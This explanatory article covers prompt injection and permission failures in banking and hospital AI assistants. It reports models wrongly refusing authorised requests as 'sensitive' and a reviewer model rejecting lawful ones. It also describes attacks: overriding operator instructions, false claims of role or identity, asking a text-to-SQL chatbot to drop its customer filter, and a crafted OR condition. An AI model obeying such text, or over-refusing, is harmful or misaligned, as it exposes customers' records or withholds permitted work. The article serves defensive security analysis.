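# Prompt injection against retrieval-augmented assistants in banking and healthcare, and the limits of role-based access control

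## How these assistants read records and how access is normally restricted

A retrieval-augmented assistant is a chatbot that fetches documents or records relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to answer from. Banks use them to answer customers' questions about their accounts, and health services use them to search and summarise patient records. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to a team at Facebook AI Research, which introduced it in 2020 to reduce the plausible but false answers that language models give when a question falls outside their training data. Retrieval also lets an operator add new or private records without retraining the model.

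Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's or the user's. It is more dangerous in a bank or hospital assistant than in a chatbot without records, because the assistant works on private data and strangers write some of the text that reaches it. These organisations usually restrict access with role-based access control (RBAC), which assigns permissions to roles, such as teller or nurse, and roles to people. How much RBAC protects depends on whose identity the system checks, and that identity can change several times between a question and its answer.

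### One question, from login to answer

Suppose a customer, Ana, opens her bank's app and types "show my recent transactions". The bank's assistant goes through the stages set out by Mu and colleagues and in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026).

Before Ana logs in, software cuts the bank's records into short passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. The vectors go into a vector store, a database that finds text by similarity of meaning. The indexing program has to read every customer's records, so it runs under a service account, a login that belongs to the application and usually has access to more data than any one user may see. Cutting up the records affects security as well as search quality, because a passage from the middle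 of a bank statement may no longer include the name printed at the top. The store then has no record of whose passage it is unless the developers attach an account number.

When Ana logs in, the app identifies her by her password or fingerprint and keeps her customer number for the session. At this point, the app is using her own identity.

The app then hands her question to the retriever, the component that searches. The retriever turns the question into a vector q with the same embedding model and compares it with the vector d of each stored passage. A common measure is cosine similarity:

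sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The value approaches 1 as the two vectors get closer to pointing in the same direction. The retriever keeps the closest passages, a second model called a reranker sorts them more precisely, and the system fetches the original text of the best few.

That formula has no term for the person asking. If another customer, Ben, types the same words as Ana, the embedding model produces the same vector, and an unrestricted search returns the same passages. Palanisamy and colleagues describe the most common design for large services, in which the server matches each query against one global knowledge base. At Ana's bank, the search runs under the service account, and her identity affects the results only if the developers filter the search by her customer number.

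A bank does not need similarity search to list transactions. The application can send the accounts database an ordinary query that includes Ana's customer number. Here too, the application may log in with a service account rather than as Ana, in which case only the customer-number condition in the query prevents the database from returning other customers' rows.

Next the application assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before answering: the operator's instructions, Ana's question and the retrieved records. The context may include a line giving her name and customer number, but this is ordinary text that no software checks against a login. The context can also contain text from people other than Ana and the bank, such as the reference on an incoming payment, which comes from the sender.

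The model generates an answer, and the app displays it in Ana's session. The model has no login of its own and cannot verify anyone else's. If the search has put Ben's transactions into the context, the model can repeat them, and the app will show them to Ana even though it checked her identity correctly.

### Roles and records

RBAC has a short formal definition. Let U be the set of users, R the set of roles and P the set of permissions, where a permission pairs an action with a kind of record, such as "read transactions". Administrators maintain two lists:

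- UA ⊆ U × R, which assigns users to roles
- PA ⊆ P × R, which assigns permissions to roles

Under role-based access control, a user can exercise a permission if and only if at least one of the user's roles holds it. Formally, user u can exercise permission p if and only if there is some role r such that (u, r) ∈ UA and (p, r) ∈ PA, where UA is the set of user-role assignments and PA is the set of permission-role assignments. This saves a lot of administrative work. A hospital can assign a new nurse one role instead of several hundred separate permissions, and when nurses' duties change, an administrator edits the role once.

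The first limit of role-based access control follows from its definition and has nothing to do with AI. A user's permissions depend only on that user's roles. If Ana and Ben both hold only the role "customer", they have the same permissions. That role must include "read transactions" for the app to be useful, but the permission does not specify whose transactions. Similarly, a shared role can let ward nurses read medication charts, but it cannot limit one nurse to the six patients in her care tonight, so it cannot stop her from looking up her neighbour, who is a patient two floors above.

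A bank could create a separate role for every customer. With two million customers it would then have two million roles of one member each, and the saving in administration would be gone. The more practical course is to keep roles for kinds of record and add a record-level permission, a rule about whose records a person may see. For a customer u and a record x, the combined test is:

allow(u, read, x) if and only if some role of u may read records of x's kind, and x belongs to u

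For a nurse, the second condition becomes "the patient in x is now under u's care". The system has to check this at each request because the answer changes with every shift. Even "belongs to" needs defining in a bank, where two people may hold one account and a third may have power of attorney over it.

In Ana's bank, the retriever searches under the service account, so that account takes the place of u in the test. Its role may read all transactions. The RBAC check therefore works as designed when it allows a search that fetches Ben's records for Ana. The requirement that the records belong to Ana has to be added separately. The application's code can add it to every search, or the database can enforce it through row-level security, which applies the user's permissions to every query, however the query is written. A developer can also put the requirement in the operator's instructions and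 rely on the model to follow it.

### What the law requires

In the US, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) includes a "minimum necessary" standard. According to *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), organisations should not use or disclose protected health information unless they need it for a particular purpose or function. They must also review their practices and improve safeguards as needed to limit unnecessary or inappropriate access.

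According to HHS's *In limiting access, are covered entities required to completely restructure existing workflow*, the standard requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to limit access to staff who need it based on their roles, but does not oblige a hospital to redesign its offices and upgrade its computers. RBAC fits this wording well. However, the underlying test of purpose is narrower than a role. A nurse's job may include reading charts without giving her any purpose in reading the chart of a patient she does not treat, so on a plain reading the standard is a reason to have record-level permissions as well as roles.

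The rules for banks concentrate on the security of the institution as a whole. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, safeguards must keep customer records secure and confidential, protect them against anticipated threats, and prevent unauthorized access or use that would cause a customer "substantial harm or inconvenience". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reproduces this passage in a notice. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards* turn the Act's aims into a written security program that covers risk assessment, controls, testing, oversight of service providers, periodic review and reports to the board of directors.

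The guidelines define a service provider as any party permitted to access customer information through services it provides directly to the institution. A company that hosts a bank's language model appears to fit this definition, because it receives customer records in the model's context. The bank would then have to oversee that company as well as its own staff and systems.

### Instructions and data in the same text

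An attacker can put instructions into the assistant's context directly or indirectly. In direct injection, the person using the assistant types them. In indirect injection, they are in a record, document or message that the assistant later retrieves, so whoever wrote them may never have used the assistant. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical hospital example of each. In the first, someone tells a model with access to patient data to disregard its operator's instructions and list every patient with an HIV diagnosis. In the second, the instructions are in clinical notes that a documentation system has imported from elsewhere.

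Unlike direct injection, indirect injection works only if the assistant retrieves the planted text. Mu and colleagues name two conditions for success in a related attack, planting false information in a knowledge base. The planted text must resemble the target question closely enough for the retriever to select it, and once in the context it must influence the model. Both conditions also apply to planted instructions. An attacker who can write into records that the assistant routinely fetches has already met the first condition.

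*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, warns that prompt injection may not yield to the familiar remedy for hostile input that many developers expect to work. Its author is David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types fragments of SQL into a website that carelessly pastes the input into a database command, and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which they fix the command in advance and send the visitor's text separately as a value, so the database engine cannot interpret it as part of the command.

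Language models have no equivalent. A model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one from those so far. The operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved records all enter as tokens of the same kind. In a hypothetical recruitment case described by David C, an employer asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it, and the model follows that instruction. An operator can mark the CV as data and warn the model to ignore any instructions inside it, but the marks and the warning are also tokens and only affect what the model is likely to do.

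Several defences work this way. Developers can run detectors over incoming text, train models to give the operator's instructions priority, or label the untrusted parts of the context. David C accepts that such methods make attacks harder, but objects that they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He advises being suspicious of any product whose seller promises to "stop" prompt injection. He is especially wary of blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword a request endlessly. Goh and colleagues are more hopeful about that method, and screening for known injection patterns is one of their four layers of protection. The others are checks on the user's identity, checks on what the model tries to do, and human approval of serious actions.

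David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of using the comparison with SQL. The phrase adapts an older term, "confused deputy", which means a program with broad permissions that can be tricked by someone who lacks them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a model they can only make a successful attack less likely and limit the damage, mainly through safeguards outside the model that behave the same way every time. A language model may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

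He says there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. His reasoning is based on how current models process text, so a different design could weaken it. Better training can also make attacks much less likely to succeed, which may be enough for an assistant that recommends restaurants. A low success rate is not enough when the assistant has access to records, just as no bank would accept a login page that let in one stranger in a thousand, especially if strangers could keep trying with different wording.

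An assistant can also reveal the wrong record without prompt injection. If the bank has left out a record-level permission, Ana could ask an ordinary question and the search could return Ben's transactions. Even a model immune to injection could then show them to her.

### Grades of evidence

Published accounts of these attacks differ greatly in how much they establish. Five labels keep them apart:

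- Confirmed breach: real people's records reached someone with no right to them, or an attack did other real harm, and the organisation responsible or an authority has acknowledged it.
- Demonstration on a live system: researchers made a product in actual use misbehave, often with accounts of their own, and published what they did. This establishes that the weakness existed in that product at that time, without showing that any criminal used it.
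- Anonymised penetration test: a security firm attacked a client's system with the client's permission and described the outcome without naming the client. The system was real, but outsiders cannot check the account or tell how typical it is.
- Laboratory experiment: researchers built an assistant themselves, or tested a model on prepared records, and measured what happened. Experiments can yield success rates, which the other grades seldom do, but the test system may lack the controls that surround a working one.
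- Scenario: someone has explained how an attack could proceed, and nobody has reported it happening.

A confirmed breach can involve an AI tool without involving prompt injection. In May 2026 CB Financial Services, the parent of Community Bank in Pennsylvania, disclosed that an unauthorized AI application had exposed customer information. According to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator, the bank learned of the incident on May 5. Two days later the company judged it material because of the volume and sensitivity of the data, which included names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth. Accounts, payments and core systems kept working. The filing does not include the number of customers affected or the name of the application.

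WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, contrasted the case with the usual outside attack or insider sabotage and presumed that an employee had used the tool. Pape (2026), in *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach*, later reported that an employee had uploaded the data. The bank says it contacted the vendor before a model could train on the data.

A similar breach came to light in October at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore. *Johns Hopkins data exposure caused by employee using unauthorized AI tool* (Colon, 2026) also attributes it to an employee. The hospital alerted 3,182 patients and offered credit monitoring (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). The employee uploaded a spreadsheet without Social Security numbers, according to the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 (2026, *馬里蘭州約翰霍普金斯醫院員工誤用AI工具，導致逾3000名病人個資外洩*).

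Both are confirmed breaches, and the published accounts attribute them to staff uploads. None of the accounts describes text written by an attacker or an assistant that fetched the wrong person's records. RBAC and record-level permissions determine whether an employee may open a record. Stopping the employee from then copying it into an outside service requires other controls, such as limits on which websites and applications staff can use at work.

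## Asking the language model to enforce permissions

At Ana's bank, a search can fetch Ben's transactions for her unless the developers add the condition that records must belong to the customer asking. The quickest way to do this is to give the assistant broad access and state in the operator's instructions that customers may see only their own accounts, that only loan officers may see credit files, and that the current user is a customer named Ana. In some assistants, the restricted records are already in the model's context alongside these instructions. In others, the model can reach them, for example by writing a database query that the application runs under its service account.

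This is the weakest way to enforce permissions, because the rule is a request to the model and not a barrier in front of the records. Two things must happen before Ana sees Ben's transactions:

P(leak) = P(record enters the context) × P(model discloses it, given that it is there)

A working access check in the search or the database reduces the first factor to zero. A written rule only lowers the second, by an amount that depends on the model, the wording of the rule, the rest of the context and what the user types. If Ana types that she is a loan officer, the model may act on her claim instead of the developers' line about her role. Her claim has no effect on a database that takes her role from her login.

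### Mistakes without an attacker

Models can misapply an access rule even when everyone asks honest questions. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) measured this in a laboratory experiment in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*. They used Spider and BIRD, two public collections of questions that a model has to turn into SQL queries, and gave each database four roles. One role could read everything, another only some tables, a third every table but only some columns, and the last a few non-sensitive tables. They compared the model's decisions with the correct ones, using an ordinary program to work out which questions each role was entitled to have answered.

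They compared three designs:

- Prompting: one model read the policy, the user's role and the question, then either wrote the query or refused.
- Verification: one model wrote the query without seeing the policy, and a second model checked the query against it.
- Fine-tuning: the researchers trained two small models further on examples of permitted queries and correct refusals.

The main score was F1 on refusals. It combines precision, the share of refusals that were correct, with recall, the share of forbidden requests that the system refused:

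F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect system scores 1. The prompting and verification scores below are for models that saw no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Spider, prompting | Spider, verification | Spider, fine-tuned | BIRD, prompting | BIRD, verification | BIRD, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 0.88 | – | 0.70 | 0.85 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.83 | 0.88 | – | 0.76 | 0.85 | – |
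| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The separate check helped every model, but its performance depended on which model did the checking. When Llama 3.1 or Mistral 7B checked GPT-4o-mini's queries on Spider, F1 was only about 0.67. Fine-tuning produced the best score in the table, 0.93, on the collection that supplied the training examples. The same model scored 0.66 on BIRD, which has larger databases and longer policies. A model fine-tuned on a bank's current permissions may therefore become less reliable when those permissions change.

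Smaller models sometimes began a reply with "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query anyway. Software that checked only for the refusal would count such a reply as safe, and software that ran any SQL it found would fetch the data.

Verification was less accurate with longer policies. On BIRD, the short policies averaged about 2,700 characters and the long ones about 22,700. With the long policies, F1 for verification fell from 0.90 to 0.69 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.77 to 0.55 for the fine-tuned Mistral model. Klisura and colleagues also report that the share of forbidden queries the verifier let through rose from 5.5% to 33%. The 33% figure is hard to reconcile with the recall of 0.974 they give for the same long policies. If recall counts correct refusals, only 2.6% would have got through. The fall in F1 does not depend on which figure is right.

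The same researchers tested prompting and verification on OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark in which a model reads a person's permissions and a request, then must choose full, partial or no access. Easy questions involve one permission, medium ones three and hard ones five. With prompting alone, GPT-4o-mini's average F1 over the three answers fell from 0.29 on easy questions to 0.20 on hard ones. Verification raised these scores to 0.38 and 0.25. When the correct answer was full access, prompting scored zero on both medium and hard questions. Larger models also did worse on hard questions in the benchmark's original tests, where GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 0.7 for each answer on easy questions and below 0.3 on hard ones.

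All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can do much better. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,215 access requests, with policies written in two formal languages, OpenFGA and Cedar. Qwen3.5-27B, a 2026 model small enough for an organisation to run itself, decided 99.1% of the requests correctly. It wrongly refused ten requests and wrongly approved one, letting a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests.

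A score of 99.1% is far above the OrgAccess results, and it shows that a current model can follow precise rules when it has all the relevant facts and nobody is trying to mislead it. The practical benefit is limited, though, because once a bank has written its policy in Cedar, the Cedar engine can decide every request by fixed rules. The researchers used the engines' decisions as the answer key. The examples also came from public sources, so a model may have seen some of them in training.

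Results are less reassuring when the model has to act as well as judge. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in April and May 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The laboratory experiment used 135 pairs of tasks in a fictional consulting firm. Both tasks in a pair made the same request, such as emailing a client's contact list. They differed only in one fact about authority, for example the user's permissions or whether the document asking for the email came from a verified colleague. A model passed a pair only if it did the permitted task and declined the other, so always refusing scored zero.

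With no information about authority, the models passed 5.8% of pairs, which is random variation because they received the same input for both halves of each pair. With a list of permissions and a trustworthy label on each document, they passed 49%. They still failed 37% of the authorised requests, and when they gave a reason, it was most often that the material was sensitive, even though the user had permission to handle it. Siu and colleagues calculated that an outside check blocking every unauthorised action would raise the pass rate to 63%. The additional 14 percentage points are pairs in which the model did both the permitted task and the forbidden one. The same pattern appeared in a smaller hospital test.

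Long conversations also make permissions harder to enforce. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models as gatekeepers of protected information, such as a salary database that an HR director could consult but an engineer could not. Some simulated users falsely claimed to have authorisation or tried role-play. Privacy violations increased as the conversations went on. In a bank, this would favour a customer who kept the conversation going over one who asked only once.

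### Secrets placed in the instructions

Researchers have also tested a simpler rule than any bank's permissions, which is to keep a secret from everyone. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) placed a random 16-character code in the system prompt, the part of the context that holds the operator's instructions, and told each model never to reveal it. They tested 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to extract the code through direct injection.

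It succeeded with 296 models and failed with 50. The researchers could not test another 17, for example because a model handled only audio. The models that did not reveal the code included Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.7 and every GPT-6 model in the catalogue, which the researchers froze on October 6, 2026. Newer models generally did better, but GPT-5.4 revealed the code while the older GPT-5 did not.

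A random code has no meaning, so the experiment does not show that a model would release a patient's diagnosis as readily. If a model kept the code, that shows only that it resisted the methods this attacker tried. Enforcing permissions is also harder in one respect than keeping a code from everyone. A model can protect the code by refusing every request for it, but a hospital assistant has to give the same chart to one nurse and withhold it from another. Serpa and colleagues advise developers to keep secrets out of the system prompt. They cite the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, which warns against using the prompt "as a security control".

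In another laboratory experiment, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested how long a written rule lasts against a patient attacker. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro three secrets, including a database access code, and turned off its built-in safety filters. An automated attacker made ten attempts per round and used the replies to prepare the next round. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company.

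Plain rules never to reveal credentials held until round 49, or about 490 attempts. Marking the user's text as data worked until round 84. The most durable defence that relied on the model to protect itself was repeating the security rules at the beginning and end of the instructions, which failed in round 277, after about 2,770 attempts. Combining these defences worked better than using any one alone. With a screen on incoming messages added, 5,000 attempts extracted only fragments of the instructions and none of the three secrets.

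A filter in ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions had no recorded leaks in what Deep and colleagues count as 15,000 attacks. But the filter and the scoring both looked for exact matches, so both would have missed an encoded or reworded secret, as the researchers acknowledge. Such a filter must also be given the strings to block in advance. That is easy with three codes and much harder with the records of two million customers, each entitled to see a different part.

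In a separate test without added defences, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all revealed the three secrets with their normal safety settings on. GPT-5.4 and Gemini took ten rounds to reach their worst leak, and Claude took 300.

### Twenty-four models as bank assistants

*I Tested 24 AI Banking Chatbots; They Were All Exploitable* (Leal, 2026) reports one such test, a laboratory experiment in which Leal set up 24 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers as customer-service assistants for a bank. Despite the title, he did not test banks' own chatbots. Leal is an applied AI researcher at TELUS Digital, an outsourcing company.

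Automated direct injection worked on every model, with success rates from 1% to over 64%. One model disclosed how the bank scored creditworthiness, including the weights given to payment history, credit utilisation and mix of accounts. Another produced detailed eligibility documentation meant only for staff. As in the database experiment, some replies contained a refusal followed by an answer.

Leal does not report obtaining any customer's records. Scoring rules and eligibility criteria are the bank's secrets, and a fraudster could use them to design a loan application that passes. Ben's transactions are private personal information, and disclosing them is subject to the privacy and security laws that banks must follow.

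The two also differ in how they could leak. If a bank writes its scoring rules into the instructions, they are in the context of every conversation, and the first factor in the formula above is 1. Ben's transactions are in the context only if the search or a query fetched them. A clever question could therefore expose a bank's scoring rules even if a proper access check protected its customers' records. Without such a check, the weakness Leal found would also apply to the records.

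The article is a short account for compliance staff and gives ranges instead of results for each model. It also leaves open whether the scoring weights were in the models' instructions. This matters because a model can invent plausible weights when asked for them, and in another of Leal's tests a model invented customer testimonials.

### Repeated attempts

The lowest success rate in the banking test, 1%, may sound tolerable, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

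P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 500:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.0066 ≈ 0.993

Over 500 attempts, the attacker has about a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. An automated attacker can make 500 attempts quickly, and one success may be enough if the reply contains another person's record.

Small tests can easily miss a weakness of this size. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI assistants, includes a log-analysis assistant that has to protect a card number. Attacks succeeded in one of 15 attempts against Claude Opus and in none of 15 against GPT-5.4 or Gemini. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would get through 15 independent attempts without a leak 86% of the time, so a score of 0 out of 15 is weak evidence of what would happen in 500 attempts.

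Real attempts are rarely independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. Suppose an attacker has 100 wordings, one of which always works on an assistant while the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%. Repeating one randomly chosen wording 500 times still gives only a 1% chance of success, but trying each wording once is certain to work. An average over many kinds of attack, like the rates in the banking test, would be the same for this assistant as for one that fails at random on 1% of attempts.

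Some models also resist nearly everything that a particular attacker can think of. After the attackers had extracted codes from most models in the OpenRouter catalogue, they held about 2,700 more conversations, mainly with the remaining models, and obtained one more code. A steady success rate of 1% would have produced about 27.

An attacker who learns from failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. In the experiment by Deep and colleagues, the defence that repeated its rules at both ends leaked something in 0.4% of attempts over 25 rounds and in 3.8% over 277, so the attacker was probably improving. The researchers also point to long periods without a leak followed by a sudden breakthrough, but this is weaker evidence of learning because independent attempts with a low chance of success produce the same pattern.

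The bank can also lock an account after ten suspicious messages, which limits an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt to about a 9.6% chance before the lock. Fifty accounts would bring the total back to 500 attempts, so the limit works only if opening or stealing accounts is difficult.

### When permissions exist only in prose

Some organisations have access rules that exist only as written text. A patient's chart may include a note that she does not want her brother, who works on the same ward, to know about a diagnosis. A bank may have twenty years of memos that nobody has labelled by customer or department. A conventional access check cannot handle either case because it needs a field to test.

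Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025), in *ARBITER*, argue that conventional filters need exact labels, which take a lot of work to update and are imperfect anyway. *Permit* (2026) similarly argues that rule-based controls for language models need more maintenance as roles and permission levels multiply. ARBITER instead gives a model plain-language descriptions of the roles, so changing a role means editing its description. The model checks whether the user's role fits the question, the system searches for suitable documents, and the model then writes an answer and checks that too.

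Since real company records are hard to obtain, the researchers tested ARBITER on the game Dungeons & Dragons. Descriptions of 603 spells served as the documents and character classes as the roles, so a wizard, for instance, could not read about healing spells reserved for clerics. The system was supposed to block 261 of the 389 test questions. The best of four models, Qwen2.5-14B from 2024, reached 85% accuracy and an F1 of 89%, with 87% precision and 91% recall. Those rates imply the system let through about 24 forbidden questions and wrongly blocked about 35 of the 128 permitted ones.

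A conventional filter that matched roles to labels, with the same model writing the answers, reached 91% accuracy and an F1 of 93%. Its recall of 0.98 means that about five forbidden questions got through. The game probably made this filter look worse than it would in a bank. Some failures occurred because the model already knew the spells from its training and could describe them without the document, whereas it would not have learned Ben's current balance in training. Lorenzo and colleagues accept that the remaining gap may be too large for heavily regulated finance. Their test also did not include a determined attacker.

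Organisations can also use a model to interpret the prose once, before anyone asks a question. Jing and colleagues cite several projects that translate written requirements into formal rules. *Reparo* (2026), a paper on generating and checking access policies, cites another, Prose2Policy. It produces rules in Rego, a language that software can execute. A hospital could have a model propose labels or rules, ask staff to correct them, and use ordinary software to apply them to each request. Users could then no longer talk the model into an exception, although text in a document might still mislead it while assigning labels.

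The remaining restrictions have to be judged when the question is asked, such as whether an answer would indirectly reveal the diagnosis to the brother. A model can make this judgement after an ordinary permission check, with the power only to refuse access. Its mistakes then cannot expose a record that the first check has blocked, but they can block legitimate requests. When Jing and colleagues added a second model to review the decisions of Qwen3.5-27B, the reviewer removed the only wrong approval but also rejected 171 lawful requests that the first model had allowed. On a hospital ward, such a rejection could keep a chart from a nurse who needs it immediately.

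## Customer questions that change the database query

Some assistants look up accounts by text-to-SQL, in which a language model turns a customer's question into a database query and the application runs it. Customers can then ask for things the bank never built a screen for, such as what they spent on trains last spring. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* describes four steps. First, a model classifies the question. A model then writes the query, the database runs it with no model involved, and a model turns the resulting rows into a readable answer.

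The query needs a condition that limits the results to the customer asking. In the simplest design, the model writes this condition along with the rest of the query, so wording that influences the model can change whose records the database returns.

### Six transactions and one condition

Suppose the bank's transactions table has six rows. Ana is customer 101 and Ben is customer 102.

| Row | customer_id | Date | Payee or payer | Amount |
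|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 2 Nov | Grocer | −42.10 |
| 2 | 102 | 3 Nov | Pharmacy | −18.60 |
| 3 | 101 | 5 Nov | Employer | +2,150.00 |
| 4 | 102 | 6 Nov | Debt adviser | −75.00 |
| 5 | 102 | 9 Nov | Landlord | −900.00 |
| 6 | 101 | 10 Nov | Railway | −31.40 |

When Ana asks for her transactions, the model should write:

`SELECT date, payee, amount FROM transactions WHERE customer_id = 101`

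The part after WHERE is the limiting condition. The database tests it against every row and returns the rows that pass, so small changes to it have large effects:

| Limiting condition | Rows returned | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| `customer_id = 101` | 1, 3, 6 | Ana's |
| none | 1 to 6 | Ana's and Ben's |
| `customer_id = 101 OR customer_id = 102` | 1 to 6 | Ana's and Ben's |
| `customer_id = 101 AND customer_id = 102` | none | nobody's |

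The database reports no error in any of these cases because each query is valid SQL and comes from a service account that is allowed to read the whole table. A bank might itself run the version without a condition, for example to add up the day's payments.

A total can also leak another customer's data. If Ana asks how much she has spent this month, the correct answer is 73.50. Without the condition, the query returns 1,067.10. Ana sees none of Ben's rows, but she can subtract her own spending and learn that he spent 993.60. A total over two million customers would reveal almost nothing about any one of them, but a total that covers only a few people, such as one small shop's customers on one afternoon, might reveal something about an individual.

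The model can leave out the condition even when no attacker is involved. In *GROUND* (2026), a laboratory experiment on business databases shared by several client companies, a model received exact definitions of each business figure. It applied the right filters for those figures but did not infer the access policy from the definitions, and its queries exposed other companies' data on 35% of the questions. Models also break access rules they have been given. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) found that GPT-5's violation rate ranged from 2.6% to 17.8% across three collections of questions.

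### A banking chatbot in 2024

In May 2024, Blueinfy, a security firm that sells penetration tests, published *Penetrating Contextual AI Implementations*, an early account of this weakness in a bank's assistant. The article describes an anonymised test and does not name the model or give the number of attempts.

The chatbot let customers ask for recent transactions, a month's statement or their fixed deposits instead of looking for them in the bank's application. All customers' records were in one database. The developers used LangChain, a software library that connects language models to other programs, to turn each question into SQL. When a customer asked for their last five transactions, the model wrote a query that filtered by that customer's user ID.

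With each answer, the chatbot displayed its sources and a "thought process" meant to help customers understand how it had found the data or why it had failed. This display showed the testers that the query contained a filter when they asked for five transactions, and that the query had failed because of a filter when they asked for everyone's. The testers could infer that the restriction was part of the query, so a prompt might get the model to change it.

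The testers struggled mainly to get the chatbot to produce correct SQL from ordinary language, because a malformed query returned only a message that the chatbot could not fetch the data. They eventually typed a plain-English request to drop the filters and include more than one user ID. According to Blueinfy, this let one user retrieve the transactions and deposits of all users in the database.

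The article's example query joins two user IDs with OR, as in the third line of the table above, so it returns only those two users' records. To obtain everyone's records, the model must have dropped the condition or written one that every row satisfied. Either would fit the request to remove the filters, but Blueinfy does not show the final query.

Hiding the thought process would have made the testers' work slower without removing the flaw. The database could not catch the mistake because the application connected with its own credentials and not with the customer's. Blueinfy concludes that developers cannot fix this as they would an ordinary authorisation fault, by validating the user's session. That is true of the database connection by itself. The application still knows from the session who is asking, however, and Blueinfy's own recommendations depend on that knowledge:

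- tie each conversation to the customer's own account
- compare the user ID in the generated query with that account before running it
- reject any query whose condition allows more than one user ID

The last check would have stopped a query naming two customers, and the second would stop Ana from substituting Ben's number for hers. But a program that only looks for user IDs can miss a condition such as `customer_id = 101 OR amount < 0`. The only ID in it is Ana's, but every payment out of any account satisfies the second half, and on the six-row table the query returns every row. A reliable check has to analyse the logic of the whole query, or the application has to impose the limit separately from the query the model writes.

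### Experiments on prompt-to-SQL injection

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) had measured the same weakness a year earlier in a laboratory experiment, reported in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. They built a job-advertising website with a LangChain chatbot and a PostgreSQL database. They used the term prompt-to-SQL injection for prompt injection that makes a model write a harmful database query. The chatbot's database login could read and change every table, so the model was the only safeguard against a visitor doing the same.

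The tests covered two versions of the chatbot, one limited to a single database query per question and one that could run several. Each attack was run 30 times with GPT-3.5 as the model.

| Attack | Success, one query | Success, several queries |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a table, no rule against it | 100% | 100% |
| Change another user's record, no rule against it | 100% | 100% |
| Read the whole user table, no rule against it | 100% | 100% |
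| Delete a table despite a written rule | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's data despite a written rule | 100% | 100% |
| Falsify an answer through text in a job advert | 100% | 60% |
| Change a user's email address through text in a job advert | not possible | 100% |

The fifth attack is the closest to the banking case. The researchers put the logged-in user's ID in the prompt and told the model to return only that user's data. At first the rule worked. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a condition requiring the ID to be both 2 and 1. No row can satisfy that, so the database returned nothing, as in the last line of the earlier table. But when the attacker claimed to be user 2, the model left out the requirement that the ID be 1.

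This attack worked on all seven models that Pedro and colleagues tried, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. They write in one sentence that it failed on GPT-4, but the results table and surrounding discussion show that they mean the attack on the email address. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate and needed more complex wording. The paper appeared at a software engineering conference in 2025 under a new title, but the models it covers date from 2023 or earlier.

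The researchers then added four defences to a bookshop application and repeated the attacks. Read-only database permissions stopped the chatbot from deleting tables or changing records. But this role-based control again failed to protect confidentiality, because Ana needs only read access to see Ben's transactions.

Query rewriting did protect individual users' records. A program replaced each mention of a sensitive table with a smaller query that selected only the current user's rows. If the model wrote a query for the total of all transactions, the program would change it for Ana to:

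`SELECT SUM(amount) FROM (SELECT * FROM transactions WHERE customer_id = 101) AS own_rows`

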